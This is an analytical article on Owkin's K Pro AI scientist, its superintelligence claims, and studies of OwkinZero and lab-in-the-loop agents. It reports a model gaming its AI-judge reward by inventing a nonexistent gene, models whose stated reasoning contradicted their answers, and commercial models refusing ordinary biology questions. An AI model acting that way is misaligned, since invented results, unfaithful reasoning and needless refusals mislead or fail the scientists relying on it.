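# Thomas Clozel on AI Agents for Biology and Owkin's AI Scientist

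## Clozel's case for AI scientists in biology

Thomas Clozel is a French oncologist and the chief executive of Owkin, a French-American company that sells AI software to drug makers. He was an assistant professor of clinical onco-haematology at the Henri Mondor hospital in Paris and a member of Ari Melnick's laboratory at Weill Cornell Medical College, according to the World Economic Forum's short biography, *Thomas Clozel*. He founded Owkin in 2016 with Gilles Wainrib, a machine-learning specialist. The company began with federated learning, which trains one model on the records of many hospitals while each hospital keeps its own data. Its main product today is K Pro, a system of AI agents that it calls an AI scientist. Clozel thinks people cannot work out biology unaided, and Owkin wants an AI scientist that runs on its own by 2030.

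An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan steps, call tools such as databases or analysis software, and act on the results. Stanford Medicine's *Agentic AI in biomedical research* (2026) says the user's question changes from "What can you tell me?" to "What can you do for me?" An AI scientist combines several agents to carry out much of a research cycle, from question to hypothesis to test. Pascal Weinberger, Owkin's co-chief executive, told PharmaVoice that using one is like handing a thesis to a PhD student and asking for a report on the findings.

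The research Owkin wants to automate is mostly the search for drugs. It usually starts with a drug target, a molecule in the body, typically a protein, that a drug could act on. Researchers look for a compound that acts on the target, test it in cells and animals and, if it still looks promising, try it in people. Roughly 90% of the compounds that reach human trials fail, according to the trade magazine R&D World. Vert (2025), in *AI foundation models in biology*, gives the same figure and adds that a drug takes 12 to 15 years to get from discovery to approval and costs more than $2 billion. The 90% does not include ideas abandoned in the laboratory.

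### The argument

In an undated interview, Pulse 2.0's *Owkin*, Clozel said that the current system of drug development does not work, and that he thinks the reason is that "biology is too complex for the human mind alone". He recalled that as a doctor he saw medical technology advance quickly while patients benefited slowly. Jean-Philippe Vert, who was Owkin's chief R&D officer and now heads Bioptimus, makes a similar point in his slides, *Revolutionizing Biology with AI*, where he contrasts the law of motion F = ma with the "evolutionary tinkering" that produced living things. Outside Owkin, Albergotti (2026) argued in *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson* that biologists are now learning, as AI researchers did before them, that experts' own knowledge can hold up progress.

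A 90% failure rate is consistent with this explanation and with others. Drugs can also fail because they are toxic or because a trial enrolled the wrong patients. Owkin's *We are building biological artificial superintelligence* blames fragmented tools, disconnected workflows and expensive trials, and also says that biology has outgrown human intelligence. These are different problems, because good software could fix a disconnected workflow without any person or machine understanding disease better. And even if a problem is too complex for people, a machine can't necessarily solve it. The machine needs evidence that people lacked or could not take in.

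For Clozel, that evidence is patient data, because it comes closest to human disease. Most early drug research uses cells in dishes and laboratory animals. Jonas Béal, Owkin's head of product, told R&D World that researchers default to this preclinical work "just because it's easier, to be honest", whereas Owkin starts from patients and works back. Its data come from more than 800 hospitals and combine several kinds of measurement on the same people, such as tissue images and molecular profiles. Figures for the number of patients vary by source and by what is counted. Clozel speaks of tens of millions, while the company's vision page gives 3 million "characterised" patients. Without patient data, Béal said, an AI system produces only "LLM guesses".

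Patient data are appealing because a drug that works in mice but fails in people has failed at the point where the laboratory model stops resembling the patient. The weakness is that Owkin's data describe patients under standard care. Such records can show that a gene is active in people who do badly, but they cannot by themselves show that blocking it would help, because nobody in the data had it blocked. Clozel is aware of this limitation. He told Pulse 2.0 that the field's challenge is to move from AI that predicts to AI that explains, and that whoever first works out causality in biological systems will win the race.

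His last step is that agents with the right data and tools will generate more accurate hypotheses than people do. He invites readers of the vision page to imagine "thousands of AI scientists working around the clock as one system". Accuracy matters here because a larger number of hypotheses would not be worth much on its own. Béal says that new ideas are easy to produce and that "it will always be easier to generate ideas than to validate them", even with robotic laboratories. In July 2026 Owkin hosted a panel of AI researchers, founders and investors in San Francisco. The company's write-up, *What we learned hosting the top minds in AI for biology* (2026), identified the bottleneck as "testing, not thinking".

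Clozel's case can survive this objection only if agents get better at choosing hypotheses, which would ease the bottleneck by sending fewer wrong ideas to expensive trials. Agents that only propose more ideas would make the queue longer. The panellists thought that current models are good at proposing biology no human team would have considered but poor at judging which proposals are worth pursuing, the skill his case most depends on.

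### From replacing drug companies to supplying them

The claim has changed since 2024. Sifted's conference profile from that year, *Thomas Clozel*, presented Owkin as an "end to end biopharma" company that would bring its own drugs and diagnostics to patients. In September 2024, a French outlet ran an article on Clozel whose headline Owkin's *Thomas Clozel* (2024) translates as "In 10 years, we will have replaced Big Pharma".

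By February 2025, Owkin's *Wall Street Journal features CEO Thomas Clozel* (2025) was describing a "universal AI co-pilot called K" that would lay the foundation for Biological Artificial Superintelligence (BASI), Owkin's name for its long-term goal. Clozel later presented the idea in the business magazine Fast Company. Owkin (2025) announced a piece there on superintelligence for biology in May, followed by notices about AI as an ally of science in July and agentic AI in October. According to the summary in Briefly's *The lab of the future*, the May article still described Owkin as building a next-generation drug company.

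In January 2026 Clozel emphasized infrastructure, calling Owkin's agents "the central connector" between patient data and the pharmaceutical industry in a press release from Owkin (2026). The release also set out a strategy of automating research through an AI scientist. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he hoped to fully automate scientific research and drug discovery. In May a colleague, Éric Durand, spoke of moving from co-pilot AI "towards automated researchers", according to a headline that Owkin (2026) reproduced. By September Owkin (2026) was introducing itself as the pioneer of "the first automated AI scientist" in a release about a deal with the drug maker Servier.

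So Owkin's technical ambition grew while its commercial ambition became, for now, more modest. pharmaphorum's *Boehringer signs AI drug discovery deal with Owkin* (2026) reported that Boehringer Ingelheim had joined Sanofi and AstraZeneca as a K Pro customer by September 2026. The 2024 headline had described Owkin as replacing these companies. Clozel told Pulse 2.0 that Owkin packaged its technology into a single product because drug companies, which used to buy AI as a service, now have AI teams of their own that want tools.

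### What would count as superintelligence

People at Owkin define BASI differently. In the January 2026 press release, Clozel called it "AI that can reason about biology at scale". That definition sets no threshold, and several existing systems arguably meet it already. He has also defined it more strictly, as an AI that reliably proposes new disease biology that then proves correct. Béal told R&D World that BASI arrives when more than 50% of drugs that enter trials with the associated biological rationale succeed. The most demanding definition is on the company's vision page, which describes a system that works on its own, improves itself and outperforms people in every field of the life sciences.

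Testing Clozel's stricter version would mean recording the system's proposals before anyone runs the experiments, checking that they are new, and counting how many prove correct. That is feasible within a few years if "correct" means confirmed in cells or tissue, but takes as long as a trial if it means confirmed in patients. The test also needs a definition of "reliably", since a success rate of one in two would be extraordinary for new biology and poor for most other purposes. Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, told Scientific American that designing the optimal experiment is a "hard-hard problem", meaning that a solution is hard to produce and also hard to verify. Her team therefore tested its AI on a protein that glows green, which gives the kind of fast, unambiguous result that disease biology seldom offers.

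Béal's benchmark is the clearest of the three and the slowest. Trial outcomes are on record, but a few successes would prove little. If ten such drugs completed their trials, four successes would be hard to explain if the true success rate were still 10%, but nine would have to succeed to rule out a true rate of 50% or lower at the usual 5% significance level. A company could also raise its rate by choosing safer projects, such as a new drug against a target that other drugs have already shown to work, so a fair test would compare its drugs with others of similar risk.

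The company's version is the hardest to verify because doing so requires a list of life science domains, a human standard for each, and evidence that the system improves itself. If people remained better in even one domain, that version would be false.

A system could also meet one of these definitions without meeting the others. An AI could be right about new disease biology, as Clozel's definition requires, but the resulting drugs could fail for toxicity and miss Béal's 50%. Better selection among known targets could achieve Béal's 50% with no new biology and with people making every decision. The company's definition seems to include Clozel's, since finding disease mechanisms is a life science domain, but it does not include Béal's. If human drug developers succeed about 10% of the time, a system that succeeded 20% of the time would exceed them and still fall far short of 50%.

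Béal has since worded the definition differently, telling Buntz (2026), in *Q&A*, that Owkin will have achieved BASI when K Pro can make "discoveries humans alone could not make". This standard is less demanding than it sounds, because microscopes and DNA sequencers also meet it. It is also hard to check, because that requires knowing what people would have found without help. The meaning of any announcement that BASI has arrived will depend on which of these definitions the speaker is using.

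### The road to 2030

Owkin's vision page lays out three stages. Today K Pro is "co-piloted" and supports decisions about which targets to pursue, how to run trials and where to do business. In the "semi-autonomous" stage, the AI scientist moves into hospitals as well as drug companies and starts to generate intellectual property that Owkin owns. In 2030 it is meant to be "autonomous", with its own IP portfolio, and "designing the majority of new drugs". This last goal revives some of the 2024 ambition, because owning the designs would make Owkin more than a supplier.

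Despite their names, the stages mostly describe where the system works and who owns the output. Owkin does not list the decisions that pass from people to software at each stage. The move into hospitals has begun, at least as a trial. Gustave Roussy (2026), a French cancer centre, is putting K Pro alongside its clinicians and researchers to measure what it adds to their existing methods. Clozel called this "exactly the test that matters", but it is a test of usefulness, and the doctors stay in charge. Béal told Buntz that the validation and trust gained with customers would form the basis for increasingly automated behaviour. That is sensible, but it gives no reason to expect such behaviour by a particular year.

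The 2030 date is out of reach if "new drugs" means newly approved drugs. According to Owkin's panel write-up, a drug typically takes 14 years from target to approval, so one approved in 2030 would have begun in 2016, the year Clozel founded the company. The panellists reckoned that AI, deployed well across the whole pipeline, could cut this to six or seven years. On that schedule, a drug begun in 2026 would be approved in 2032 or 2033, and one begun in 2030 would be approved in 2036 or 2037. The head of Novartis appears to be more cautious, expecting a cut from 12 years to 8 within a decade, according to a headline in AIAIAI.FYI's *Health & biomed*. AI can shorten the steps before and between trials, but not the time a patient takes to respond to a drug.

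If "new drugs" means newly designed ones, the 2030 date is much less absurd, because design can move quickly. *Anthropic rachète la biotech d'un seul chercheur qui pilotait 11 labos* (Lausson, 2026) reports that Mithril Medicine, a company with one employee, used Anthropic's AI model Claude to coordinate 11 laboratories and took a treatment for a muscle disease from idea to results in mice in under 18 months. At that pace, several rounds of design fit between now and 2030. But mouse results come before the stage at which 90% of drugs fail, so many designs would be weak evidence that they were any good.

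Owkin's own guests expected slower and more modest progress. When asked when an AI system might design a single drug from end to end, they converged on the early 2030s, with a rough average of 2033, and still expected a human to validate the result. They estimated today's gains at about 10 to 15% across drug development timelines, and up to 50% on narrow tasks such as generating hypotheses and sorting literature. Several of them build such systems professionally and had little reason to be pessimistic. Forecasts of AI have often been too slow, and 2033 may be late for one drug. But the claim about "the majority" concerns market share as well as technology. Owkin's system would have to design more drugs than the whole existing industry and rivals such as Isomorphic Labs and Insilico Medicine combined. It would also have to contend with Anthropic, which bought Mithril in October 2026 and whose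 Claude is among the models K Pro runs on.

### Assistants or replacements

Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and Robin, a system built by the research organisation FutureHouse, both appeared in Nature in May 2026. Each is a team of specialised agents that generate hypotheses, propose experiments, interpret the results and refine the hypotheses, the same cycle that Owkin wants to automate. But their makers describe the purpose quite differently from Clozel. According to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2026), both groups designed their systems to assist researchers, not replace them, with a scientist always in the loop.

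Co-Scientist, which runs on Google's Gemini 2.0 model, proposed drug candidates and combinations for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, and some showed potential benefit in cell lines. It also found new drug targets for liver fibrosis and genetic mechanisms behind antimicrobial resistance. Robin, which uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic, worked on dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. It identified a process in retinal cells that a drug might modify and suggested a compound that nobody had proposed for the disease. Both groups note that their candidates still need preclinical and clinical testing. The results show that agents can propose new disease biology that survives a first experiment, even using models that are now well behind the best. Clozel's argument also depends on agents doing this "reliably", and the results don't show how often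 the proposals are right.

More recent work has the same division of labour. In November, Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026) presented OpenScientist in *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery*. The system searches literature, forms hypotheses and runs analyses, but a scientist defines the questions.

Google and FutureHouse design their systems to keep a scientist in the loop, while under Owkin's timetable that role is temporary. The difference is smaller in daily use. When Owkin announced a partnership with Estonia in September 2026, it described K Pro as working alongside research teams, "with scientists shaping every hypothesis, decision, and discovery". Two months earlier, at the end of its write-up of its San Francisco panel, it had called the same product an "autonomous AI scientist".

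## How K Pro works and how its biology model is trained

K Pro looks much like any chatbot, and users type their questions in plain language. A general-purpose language model then decides which databases, analysis programs and specialist agents to use, which Owkin calls orchestration. According to Owkin's *K Pro's architecture*, the model can also follow written procedures called skills, connect to a customer's own systems, and write a new program when no existing tool fits.

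### From question to answer

In an example from Owkin's *What is K Pro?*, a researcher asks for the best bladder cancer targets for an antibody-drug conjugate, a drug in which an antibody carries a poison to cells with a certain protein on their surface. K Pro first turns the request into conditions. The protein must sit on the cell surface, most bladder tumours should have plenty of it, and vital healthy tissues should have almost none. Tumour cells that lack the protein might survive the treatment, so K Pro also checks how evenly the protein is spread and whether the poison could reach those cells from their neighbours.

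It then selects the patients. Clozel has given the example of a search that narrows 4,000 patients to 300. Choosing the filter is as much a scientific decision as a technical one, because a loose filter mixes different diseases together and a strict one leaves few people to compare. If one in twenty of the 300 has a particular mutation, only 15 patients with that mutation are available for the comparison.

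The analysis tools measure how active each candidate gene is in whole tumour samples, in single cells and at mapped positions in the tissue. They then compare the results with healthy tissue. K Pro combines the scores into a ranked list of targets, with plots and evidence for each. The researcher can ask follow-up questions, add a search for rival trials and patents, or save the whole series of steps for reuse. Owkin says every answer can be traced to the prompt, the tools and data used, and the order of the steps.

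Plain-language questions do not always work in K Pro. Owkin's prompting guide, based on more than 500 real interactions, describes a user who asked which cell types express the gene CD137 and got brain tumour data because the question did not name a cancer. Another user asked about VISTA and got an error because the database lists that gene as VSIR. The guide recommends naming the analysis, gene, level of detail, chart type and patient group, which requires a fair knowledge of the data.

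The tools can also be wrong, even when they plot real patient data. In May 2026 Owkin fixed an error that had put mutations in the wrong group when K Pro compared those that drive cancer with those that do not. Plotting real data is still an advantage over a chatbot answering from memory, and Owkin argues in *Our most commonly asked questions* that such plots "cannot be invented".

### Skills and autonomy

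A skill specifies which features to compute, which data and tools to use, and how to combine the results into a ranking. Owkin writes some skills, and outside experts and customers contribute others. Skills are written in ordinary language, so users can edit them without code. Owkin's *On K Pro skills* gives the conjugate ranking as an example. Owkin's experts set its weights by hand because there were too few confirmed good targets to learn them from. A user can change the weights, for instance to count published literature less and spatial data more.

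Skills make the method consistent and open to inspection, but they don't guarantee that its results are correct. Owkin acknowledges that K Pro has no single score that gives a calibrated probability of success. A drug company can use it to rank one target above another, but not to learn whether the better one has a 10% or a 40% chance of working, which is what the company would most like to know before paying for a trial.

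Owkin's *How K Pro works* lists three modes. In "co-pilot" mode, the user asks one question after another. In "semi-autonomous" mode, the user picks a skill and K Pro runs it from start to finish. In "broad autonomous campaigns", several agents pursue different hypotheses in parallel. These names resemble the stages of Owkin's road to 2030 but refer to much less autonomy, since a semi-autonomous run here only carries out a skill that a person chose. Owkin says it is still developing an AI scientist that generates hypotheses and pursues them after light prompting.

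### What Owkin owns and what it buys

Owkin uses outside models for K Pro's general reasoning. Since May 2026 all K Pro services have run on Anthropic's Claude 4 models, although Owkin says customers can substitute another. Béal had earlier told R&D World that Owkin used models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the open-weight community, and that it could not retrain most of them. Owkin instead improves the prompts, tools and instructions around them. The literature search comes from the company Consensus, and much of the gene and tumour data comes from public databases such as The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA).

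Owkin has its own skills, specialist models and access to patient data. Its commercial case has to depend on these, because any rival can also pay to use Claude.

The size of the data network depends on what Owkin counts. Its homepage lists 840 hospitals and 25 million patients, while Owkin's *Our patient data network* lists 104 data partners. Both can be right, because one partner may run several hospitals. In a January 2026 press release, Owkin cited "over 800 hospitals from 104 healthcare centers", or about eight hospitals per partner. Two other figures in the documentation are harder to reconcile with these: a "104-hospital" network, which apparently counts each partner as a hospital, and 164 academic institutions.

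K Pro can search MOSAIC, Owkin's best-known dataset, which is an atlas of tumours that records gene activity and where in the tissue it occurs. In May 2026, according to Owkin's *What data is available in K-Pro?*, MOSAIC covered 2,716 patients and 11 types of cancer. Access to the full dataset requires a licence. The free version includes 60 MOSAIC patients, 15 of whom had bladder cancer, so a free user who asked the bladder cancer question would rely mostly on public data.

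Pathology Explorer, for example, is a specialist agent that analyses images of stained tumour tissue, the slides that pathologists examine under a microscope. An image model trained on more than 200,000 annotations finds the cells and sorts them into six types, including cancer cells and several kinds of immune cell. The agent then calculates how many cells there are, how densely they are packed and which types lie close together. A researcher could use it to ask whether lung cancer patients with more immune cells in their tumours lived longer, and get survival curves in response.

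Since January 2026, Pathology Explorer has also been available inside Claude through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to outside tools. Clozel called such interoperability "the future of biopharma discoveries". The agent covers 27 groups of tumours from TCGA, so Claude users apply a model trained on Owkin's hospital slides to public ones. Claude can do the orchestrating with or without K Pro, but it needs a specialist model to count the cells, and Owkin supplies that model.

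### The claim of 20-fold productivity

Owkin launched K Navigator, its first agent product, in May 2025 and announced that the product would "speed up breakthroughs in biomedical research by 20x". According to a footnote, this figure is an average across various tasks. In the two examples given, plotting gene activity across a tissue took one minute instead of three days, and annotating a drug target was on average 75% faster.

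These gains are very different. Even counting only eight hours a day, three days is 1,440 minutes, so the plot was at least 1,440 times faster. If "75% faster" means that annotation took a quarter of the time, that gain was fourfold. Owkin does not say which other tasks it included or how it averaged them, and the result depends heavily on the method. The simple average of 1,440 and 4 is 722, but a researcher who used to spend three days on each job would now need about three quarters of a day for both, an eightfold gain.

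Even a true 20-fold gain on these tasks would not make research 20 times faster. If the tasks took up a fifth of a researcher's week, eliminating them would raise output by a quarter. Breakthroughs also depend on experiments, which K Navigator does not run. Université Paris-Saclay worded the claim more carefully when it adopted K Pro Free, saying the tool can cut the average time for "certain tasks" by a factor of 20.

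The fourfold figure seems a better guide to substantial work. At the K Pro launch in October 2025, Owkin (2025) said its own teams now identified drug targets in 3 months instead of more than 12, again about four times faster. This is the company's own estimate, and it measures the speed of choosing targets rather than their quality.

### OwkinZero

At that launch Owkin placed OwkinZero, its own language model for biology, at the "core" of K Pro. In the current documentation it has a smaller role, as one of several specialist models that skills can call while Claude orchestrates. Béal said it was not part of what Owkin was building for Sanofi. OwkinZero is still the most direct test of whether Owkin can teach a machine to reason about biology, because Owkin's researchers published the training method and the scores.

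In *OwkinZero*, Bigaud, Cabeli and colleagues (2025) started with versions of Qwen3, a family of models that anyone can download and retrain. The versions had 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. For training and testing, they built eight sets of two-option questions from patient data, drug experiments and public databases. They report over 300,000 questions in total, but the sizes they list add up to about 286,000.

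One yes-or-no question is whether a drug that inhibits the protein PIK3CA would change the activity of the gene UBL3 in muscle-invasive bladder cancer cells. The correct answer, taken from laboratory data, is no.

The training method is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The model writes its reasoning and an answer, a program checks the answer against the known result, and training makes successful responses more likely. Bigaud and colleagues chose this method because biology has many experimental results but few agreed chains of reasoning for a model to copy.

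For each question the model writes ten responses. A response can earn four points: two for correct formatting, one for choosing an option on offer and one for choosing the right option. The content of the reasoning earns nothing. Each response then receives a score relative to the other nine:

A = (R − μ) / σ

Here R is the response's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the ten rewards. A tiny constant added to σ prevents division by zero. If all ten responses are properly formatted and six are right, the right ones get a reward of 4 and the wrong ones 3, so the mean is 3.6. The right responses then score about +0.8 and the wrong ones about −1.2, and training shifts the model towards the right ones. If all ten get the same reward, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

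The accuracy percentages below are from August 2025. Guessing would score about 50%. Bigaud and colleagues left the binding-site questions out of OwkinZero's training to see whether its skills would transfer to them.

| Question type | Qwen3-32B, before training | o3-mini | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | OwkinZero-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genes in tumour cells vs surrounding tissue | 63.0 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 64.5 | 99.5 |
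| Genes in tumour vs healthy tissue | 51.7 | 50.0 | 49.6 | 49.2 | 59.5 |
| Features of a gene in a given cancer | 53.2 | 55.2 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.8 |
| Activity of groups of genes across cancers | 68.8 | 72.9 | 75.8 | 71.0 | 87.4 |
| Genes affected by inhibiting a target | 56.9 | 51.0 | 50.5 | 54.3 | 98.1 |
| Pathway most affected by a drug | 45.2 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 47.9 | 78.3 |
| Suitability of a protein as a target | 64.9 | 10.5 | 9.6 | 64.3 | 81.5 |
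| Better of two binding sites (not in training) | 78.3 | 80.0 | 72.6 | 74.3 | 71.9 |
| Average | 60.2 | 55.1 | 52.3 | 59.5 | 78.4 |

The average improvement is large, and the small model scored 76.8%, almost as high as the big one. Training also took little compute, about 18 hours on eight graphics processors for the 32-billion-parameter version. In most of the sets, the researchers kept the same genes, drugs or cancers from appearing in both training and test questions, so memorising answers would not have been enough.

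OpenAI's two models scored around 10% on the suitability of targets because they often refused to answer for safety reasons, and the researchers counted each refusal as a mistake. Without that set, o3-mini would average 61% and OwkinZero-32B 78%, still a clear lead. OwkinZero's score on that set is also doubtful, since some questions appeared in both the training and test data, and a few appeared with contradictory answers. On the features of genes, by far the largest set, the model still scored close to chance after training.

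The two scores near 100% could reflect a shortcut. A version trained only on the effects of inhibiting targets scored 91% on the comparison of tumour cells with surrounding tissue, which it had never practised. Bigaud and colleagues take this as a sign that the skill generalises, but a model that had learned to pick whichever gene is generally more active might also do well on both tasks. The comparison with surrounding tissue also had only 81 test questions, all about breast cancer. Training in some areas of biology made the models worse at the binding-site questions, where accuracy fell from 78% to 72% for the larger model and from 70% to 56% for the smaller.

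The models OwkinZero beat were not the strongest available even then. Three months earlier, Owkin had compared K Navigator with OpenAI's o3, a stronger model than o3-mini, and found the two about equal on most tasks. Commercial models have improved greatly since. OwkinZero's training set has also grown, to about 10 million questions according to Owkin's documentation, so the 2025 scores are out of date for both OwkinZero and the commercial models.

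Owkin's *Benchmarking Biology* (June 2026) describes tests of Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano, Qwen and leading commercial models on questions about how cancer cells respond to drugs. The questions covered every combination of familiar and unfamiliar drugs and cell lines. But Owkin published no scores and did not list OwkinZero among the models tested.

### Right answers with the wrong reasons

Bigaud and colleagues also tested whether the models' reasoning matched their answers. They gave another language model only the reasoning, asked which answer it supported, and compared its choice with the original model's answer. Models trained on one type of question stayed consistent. Those trained on the mixture were more accurate, but their answers often matched their reasoning significantly less well. In one case the model reasoned that no evidence linked inhibition of the protein CHEK1 to changes in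 the gene AURKA, concluded "B, No", and then answered A.

This is to be expected when the reward ignores the reasoning. It is a serious problem for Clozel's programme, because he wants AI that explains biology as well as predicting it, and because scientists may treat the displayed reasoning as a check on the answer. The evidence is limited, since the researchers were unsure how reliably a language model can judge biological reasoning. They proposed further training on good examples of reasoning. Béal has since said that Owkin wants to reward sound steps as well as correct answers.

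### Training on causes and on new ideas

Owkin has tried to teach causal reasoning more directly. *Teaching AI with reinforcement learning in a "biology video game"* (February 2026) describes 20,000 puzzles built from simulated networks of genes that switch one another on and off. Owkin's researchers let each network settle, changed the strength of one connection and let it settle again. The model received the network map and the resulting changes in gene activity, and had to find the altered connection.

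In the easy puzzles, the directly affected gene changed the most. In the hard ones, the effect grew as it spread, so the biggest change was far from its cause. Qwen3-32B solved about 10% of the hard puzzles before training and 29% afterwards, with no loss on the easy ones. Its average reward reached 3.4 out of 5. Without special training, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored about the same and Google's Gemini scored about 4.0.

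Tripling the success rate shows that a model can learn to trace effects back to causes, the ability Clozel thinks will decide the race. But the model still failed on seven in ten hard puzzles, even though it had a complete and correct map of the network, which no biologist has. Gemini's score also suggests that general progress in AI may achieve more here than specialised training of a smaller model.

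Owkin's undated post *Unlocking the next era of therapeutic discovery* describes the other experiment, in which the company trained Qwen3-8B to propose original ideas for cancer targets, a task with no answer key. Five AI judges scored each proposal for novelty, scientific rationale, suitability for a drug, clinical feasibility and likely revenue, and their combined score was the reward.

After one pass through the training data, the model was proposing the same target, the protein CXCR4, for every type of cancer. Owkin's researchers had left out the KL penalty, a common part of training that discourages a model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. Restoring it brought back the variety in targets. Bigaud and colleagues had also left it out, with less obvious harm, perhaps because a two-option question needs only one right answer, while a search for targets needs many.

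The model also exploited the scoring by proposing a treatment aimed at TREG3R, a gene that does not exist, and the judges rewarded the proposal for novelty. Owkin then began checking proposals against tables of real genes and gave a reward of zero to any that failed. This check catches invented genes, but a bad idea about a real gene would still reach the judges, whose scores for novelty and clinical feasibility Owkin found noisy.

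After three hours of training, the model's average score rose from 0.47 to 0.63, above GPT-5's 0.57. The same judging system supplied both the training rewards and these scores, so only Owkin's model had been trained to score well on it. Owkin nevertheless presents the result as a small model outperforming a much larger one at scientific discovery. It reported no laboratory results for either model's proposals. In separate work, it has studied learning from experimental results across 800 research campaigns.

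## Whether Owkin's agents learn from experimental results

Clozel has said that AI agents given feedback from the lab were 166–185% better than random at finding genes that change how cells behave. The figures come from an Owkin study of lab in the loop, a cycle in which an AI proposes experiments, receives the results and revises its next proposals. They are accurate, but random choice is a weak baseline. The model that reached 185% was already 85% better than random before it received any results, so its final score reflects prior knowledge as well as lab feedback.

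### 800 simulated campaigns

*Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues, 2026) used JUMP Cell Painting, a public dataset covering about 8,000 genes. The scientists who built the dataset switched off one gene at a time, stained the cells with six fluorescent dyes and measured their appearance under a microscope. In Owkin's study, the "lab" was a program that returned the stored result for each gene an agent chose.

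Each campaign had one target feature, such as how brightly a particular stain shows up in the nucleus. The agent chose 100 genes in each of ten rounds, so it could test 1,000 of the 8,000. Ten target features, eight conditions and ten repeats of each combination made 800 campaigns.

A gene was a hit if switching it off changed the target feature with a p-value below 0.05. The stored p-values were presumably already corrected for the number of genes tested, because an uncorrected threshold of 0.05 would flag about 400 of 8,000 genes (5%) by chance, and only 1–2% passed. A hit shows that a gene affects one aspect of a cell's appearance. It may point to a drug target, but the study did not examine whether any hits would make good targets.

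Wainrib and colleagues compared three agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet:

- The no-feedback agent saw which genes it had already tested, but not the results.
- The feedback agent also saw whether each tested gene was a hit, and its p-value.
- The register agent kept a list of hypotheses, each with a confidence level and a status such as "active" or "abandoned", and rewrote it after every round. It also received extra data on the other features that its recent hits and misses had changed.

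The second and third agents rely on in-context learning, in which a model uses information in its prompt to improve its answers without being changed itself. The agents lose what they learn when the session ends. OwkinZero's training, by contrast, permanently changed the model.

### What the feedback added

The table gives the average number of hits per campaign with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newer of the two versions tested.

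| Method | Hits | Compared with random | Compared with no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 11.0 | – | −46% |
| Classical optimiser | 19.5 | +77% | −4% |
| No-feedback agent | 20.4 | +85% | – |
| Feedback agent, shuffled results | 18.4 | +67% | −10% |
| Feedback agent | 29.3 | +166% | +44% |
| Register agent | 31.4 | +185% | +54% |

Clozel's range is the fourth column's 44–54% measured from a lower starting point. The register agent found 20.4 more hits than random choice. Of these, 9.4 came from Claude's prior knowledge of biology, 8.9 from the experimental results, and 2.1 from the register and the extra data together. The study cannot separate the effects of the register and the extra data because no agent had one without the other.

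A gain of 44% from feedback alone is still substantial, but it leaves most of the hits undiscovered. The dataset contained 152 hits for one feature. In the campaigns that the paper follows in detail, the no-feedback agent found 28 of them, the feedback agent 35 and the register agent 37. The register agent had tested an eighth of the genes and found about a quarter of the hits.

The classical optimiser, which uses no language model, fits a statistical model to the results so far. It treats genes as similar if their proteins interact, and picks genes that look promising or whose outcomes are especially uncertain. It saw every result but did no better than Claude did without seeing any. Wainrib and colleagues acknowledge that this was a weak test of classical methods. They chose the similarity measure conservatively, and genes whose proteins interact do not always affect a cell's appearance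 in the same way. A measure based on gene activity might have narrowed the gap.

In the study's most important control, Wainrib and colleagues shuffled the results, giving the feedback agent the right number of hits in each batch but assigning them to the wrong genes. They did this because a long prompt full of gene names might help a model recall relevant biology even if it ignored the results. The agent's score fell from 29.3 to 18.4, slightly below the no-feedback agent's, although that small gap could be chance. So the agent was using the information about which genes were hits. The abstract reports an effect of 13.0 hits, but that compares the register agent with a shuffled version of the simpler agent. The difference between the feedback agent and its own shuffled version is 10.9.

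The control also shows that an agent that relies on its results does badly when they are wrong, as some will be in a real laboratory. On the three features with the fewest hits, the agent scored roughly a quarter to two fifths lower with shuffled results than with no results, because it used its tests on relatives of false hits.

The agent often learned quite simple patterns. Related genes tend to have similar names, and the feedback prompt listed the five most common name prefixes among the hits so far. In one campaign, the agent found in round six that KLK4 was a hit. In round eight it tested ten more KLK genes and three of them were hits, compared with about one in 50 across the dataset. Wainrib and colleagues write that "name-prefix-driven exploitation accounts for the performance gap" in that campaign. A short program that looked for more genes with the same prefix might have achieved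 part of the gain, but the study did not include one.

The register agent is some evidence against this simple explanation, because it scored highest and its published prompt contains no list of prefixes. In an example from Owkin's *Towards AI Scientists that learn from the lab* (2026), it linked three hits, MDM2, WEE1 and TTK, because they changed the texture of the cell in the same way. The three have different functions, and a search by name would not have connected them. The agent inferred that losing any of them stopped cells from dividing, then tested other genes that control division.

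### The model that did not improve

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, feedback made little difference. The agent without feedback found 20.1 hits and the agent with feedback found 21.8, a gap that could be chance. The paper's abstract gives the gain as 0.8, but the difference between these scores is 1.7. About 45% of the genes that the feedback agent proposed were not in the dataset, though they were real genes and often from the right family. A program replaced them with random picks. The share of missing genes rose from zero in the first round to about 60% by the sixth. With Sonnet 4.6, it averaged 9%.

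Wainrib and colleagues conclude that a model must be capable enough before it can learn from feedback. They accept that the comparison cannot show which capability matters, since Sonnet 4.6 may have better knowledge, reasoning or grasp of long prompts as well as following instructions more closely. Better knowledge seems the least likely explanation, because the two versions scored almost the same without feedback.

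The comparison does not even show that Sonnet 4.5 was unable to learn, because nearly half of its choices were never tested in the simulated lab. Ordinary software could have rejected the invalid genes and prompted the model for others. Rerunning the test with that check would show whether the older model failed to learn from the results or only failed to choose genes from the list.

### The dispute over feedback

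Six months before Owkin's paper, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*. They also gave agents either true or shuffled results, using five datasets of gene experiments and five rounds of 128 genes. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent averaged about 53 hits with true results and 54 with shuffled ones. Agents built on small open models were no more sensitive to feedback, and classical methods beat them on most of the datasets. Gupta and colleagues suggested having the language model propose starting points and a simple algorithm test the most similar genes.

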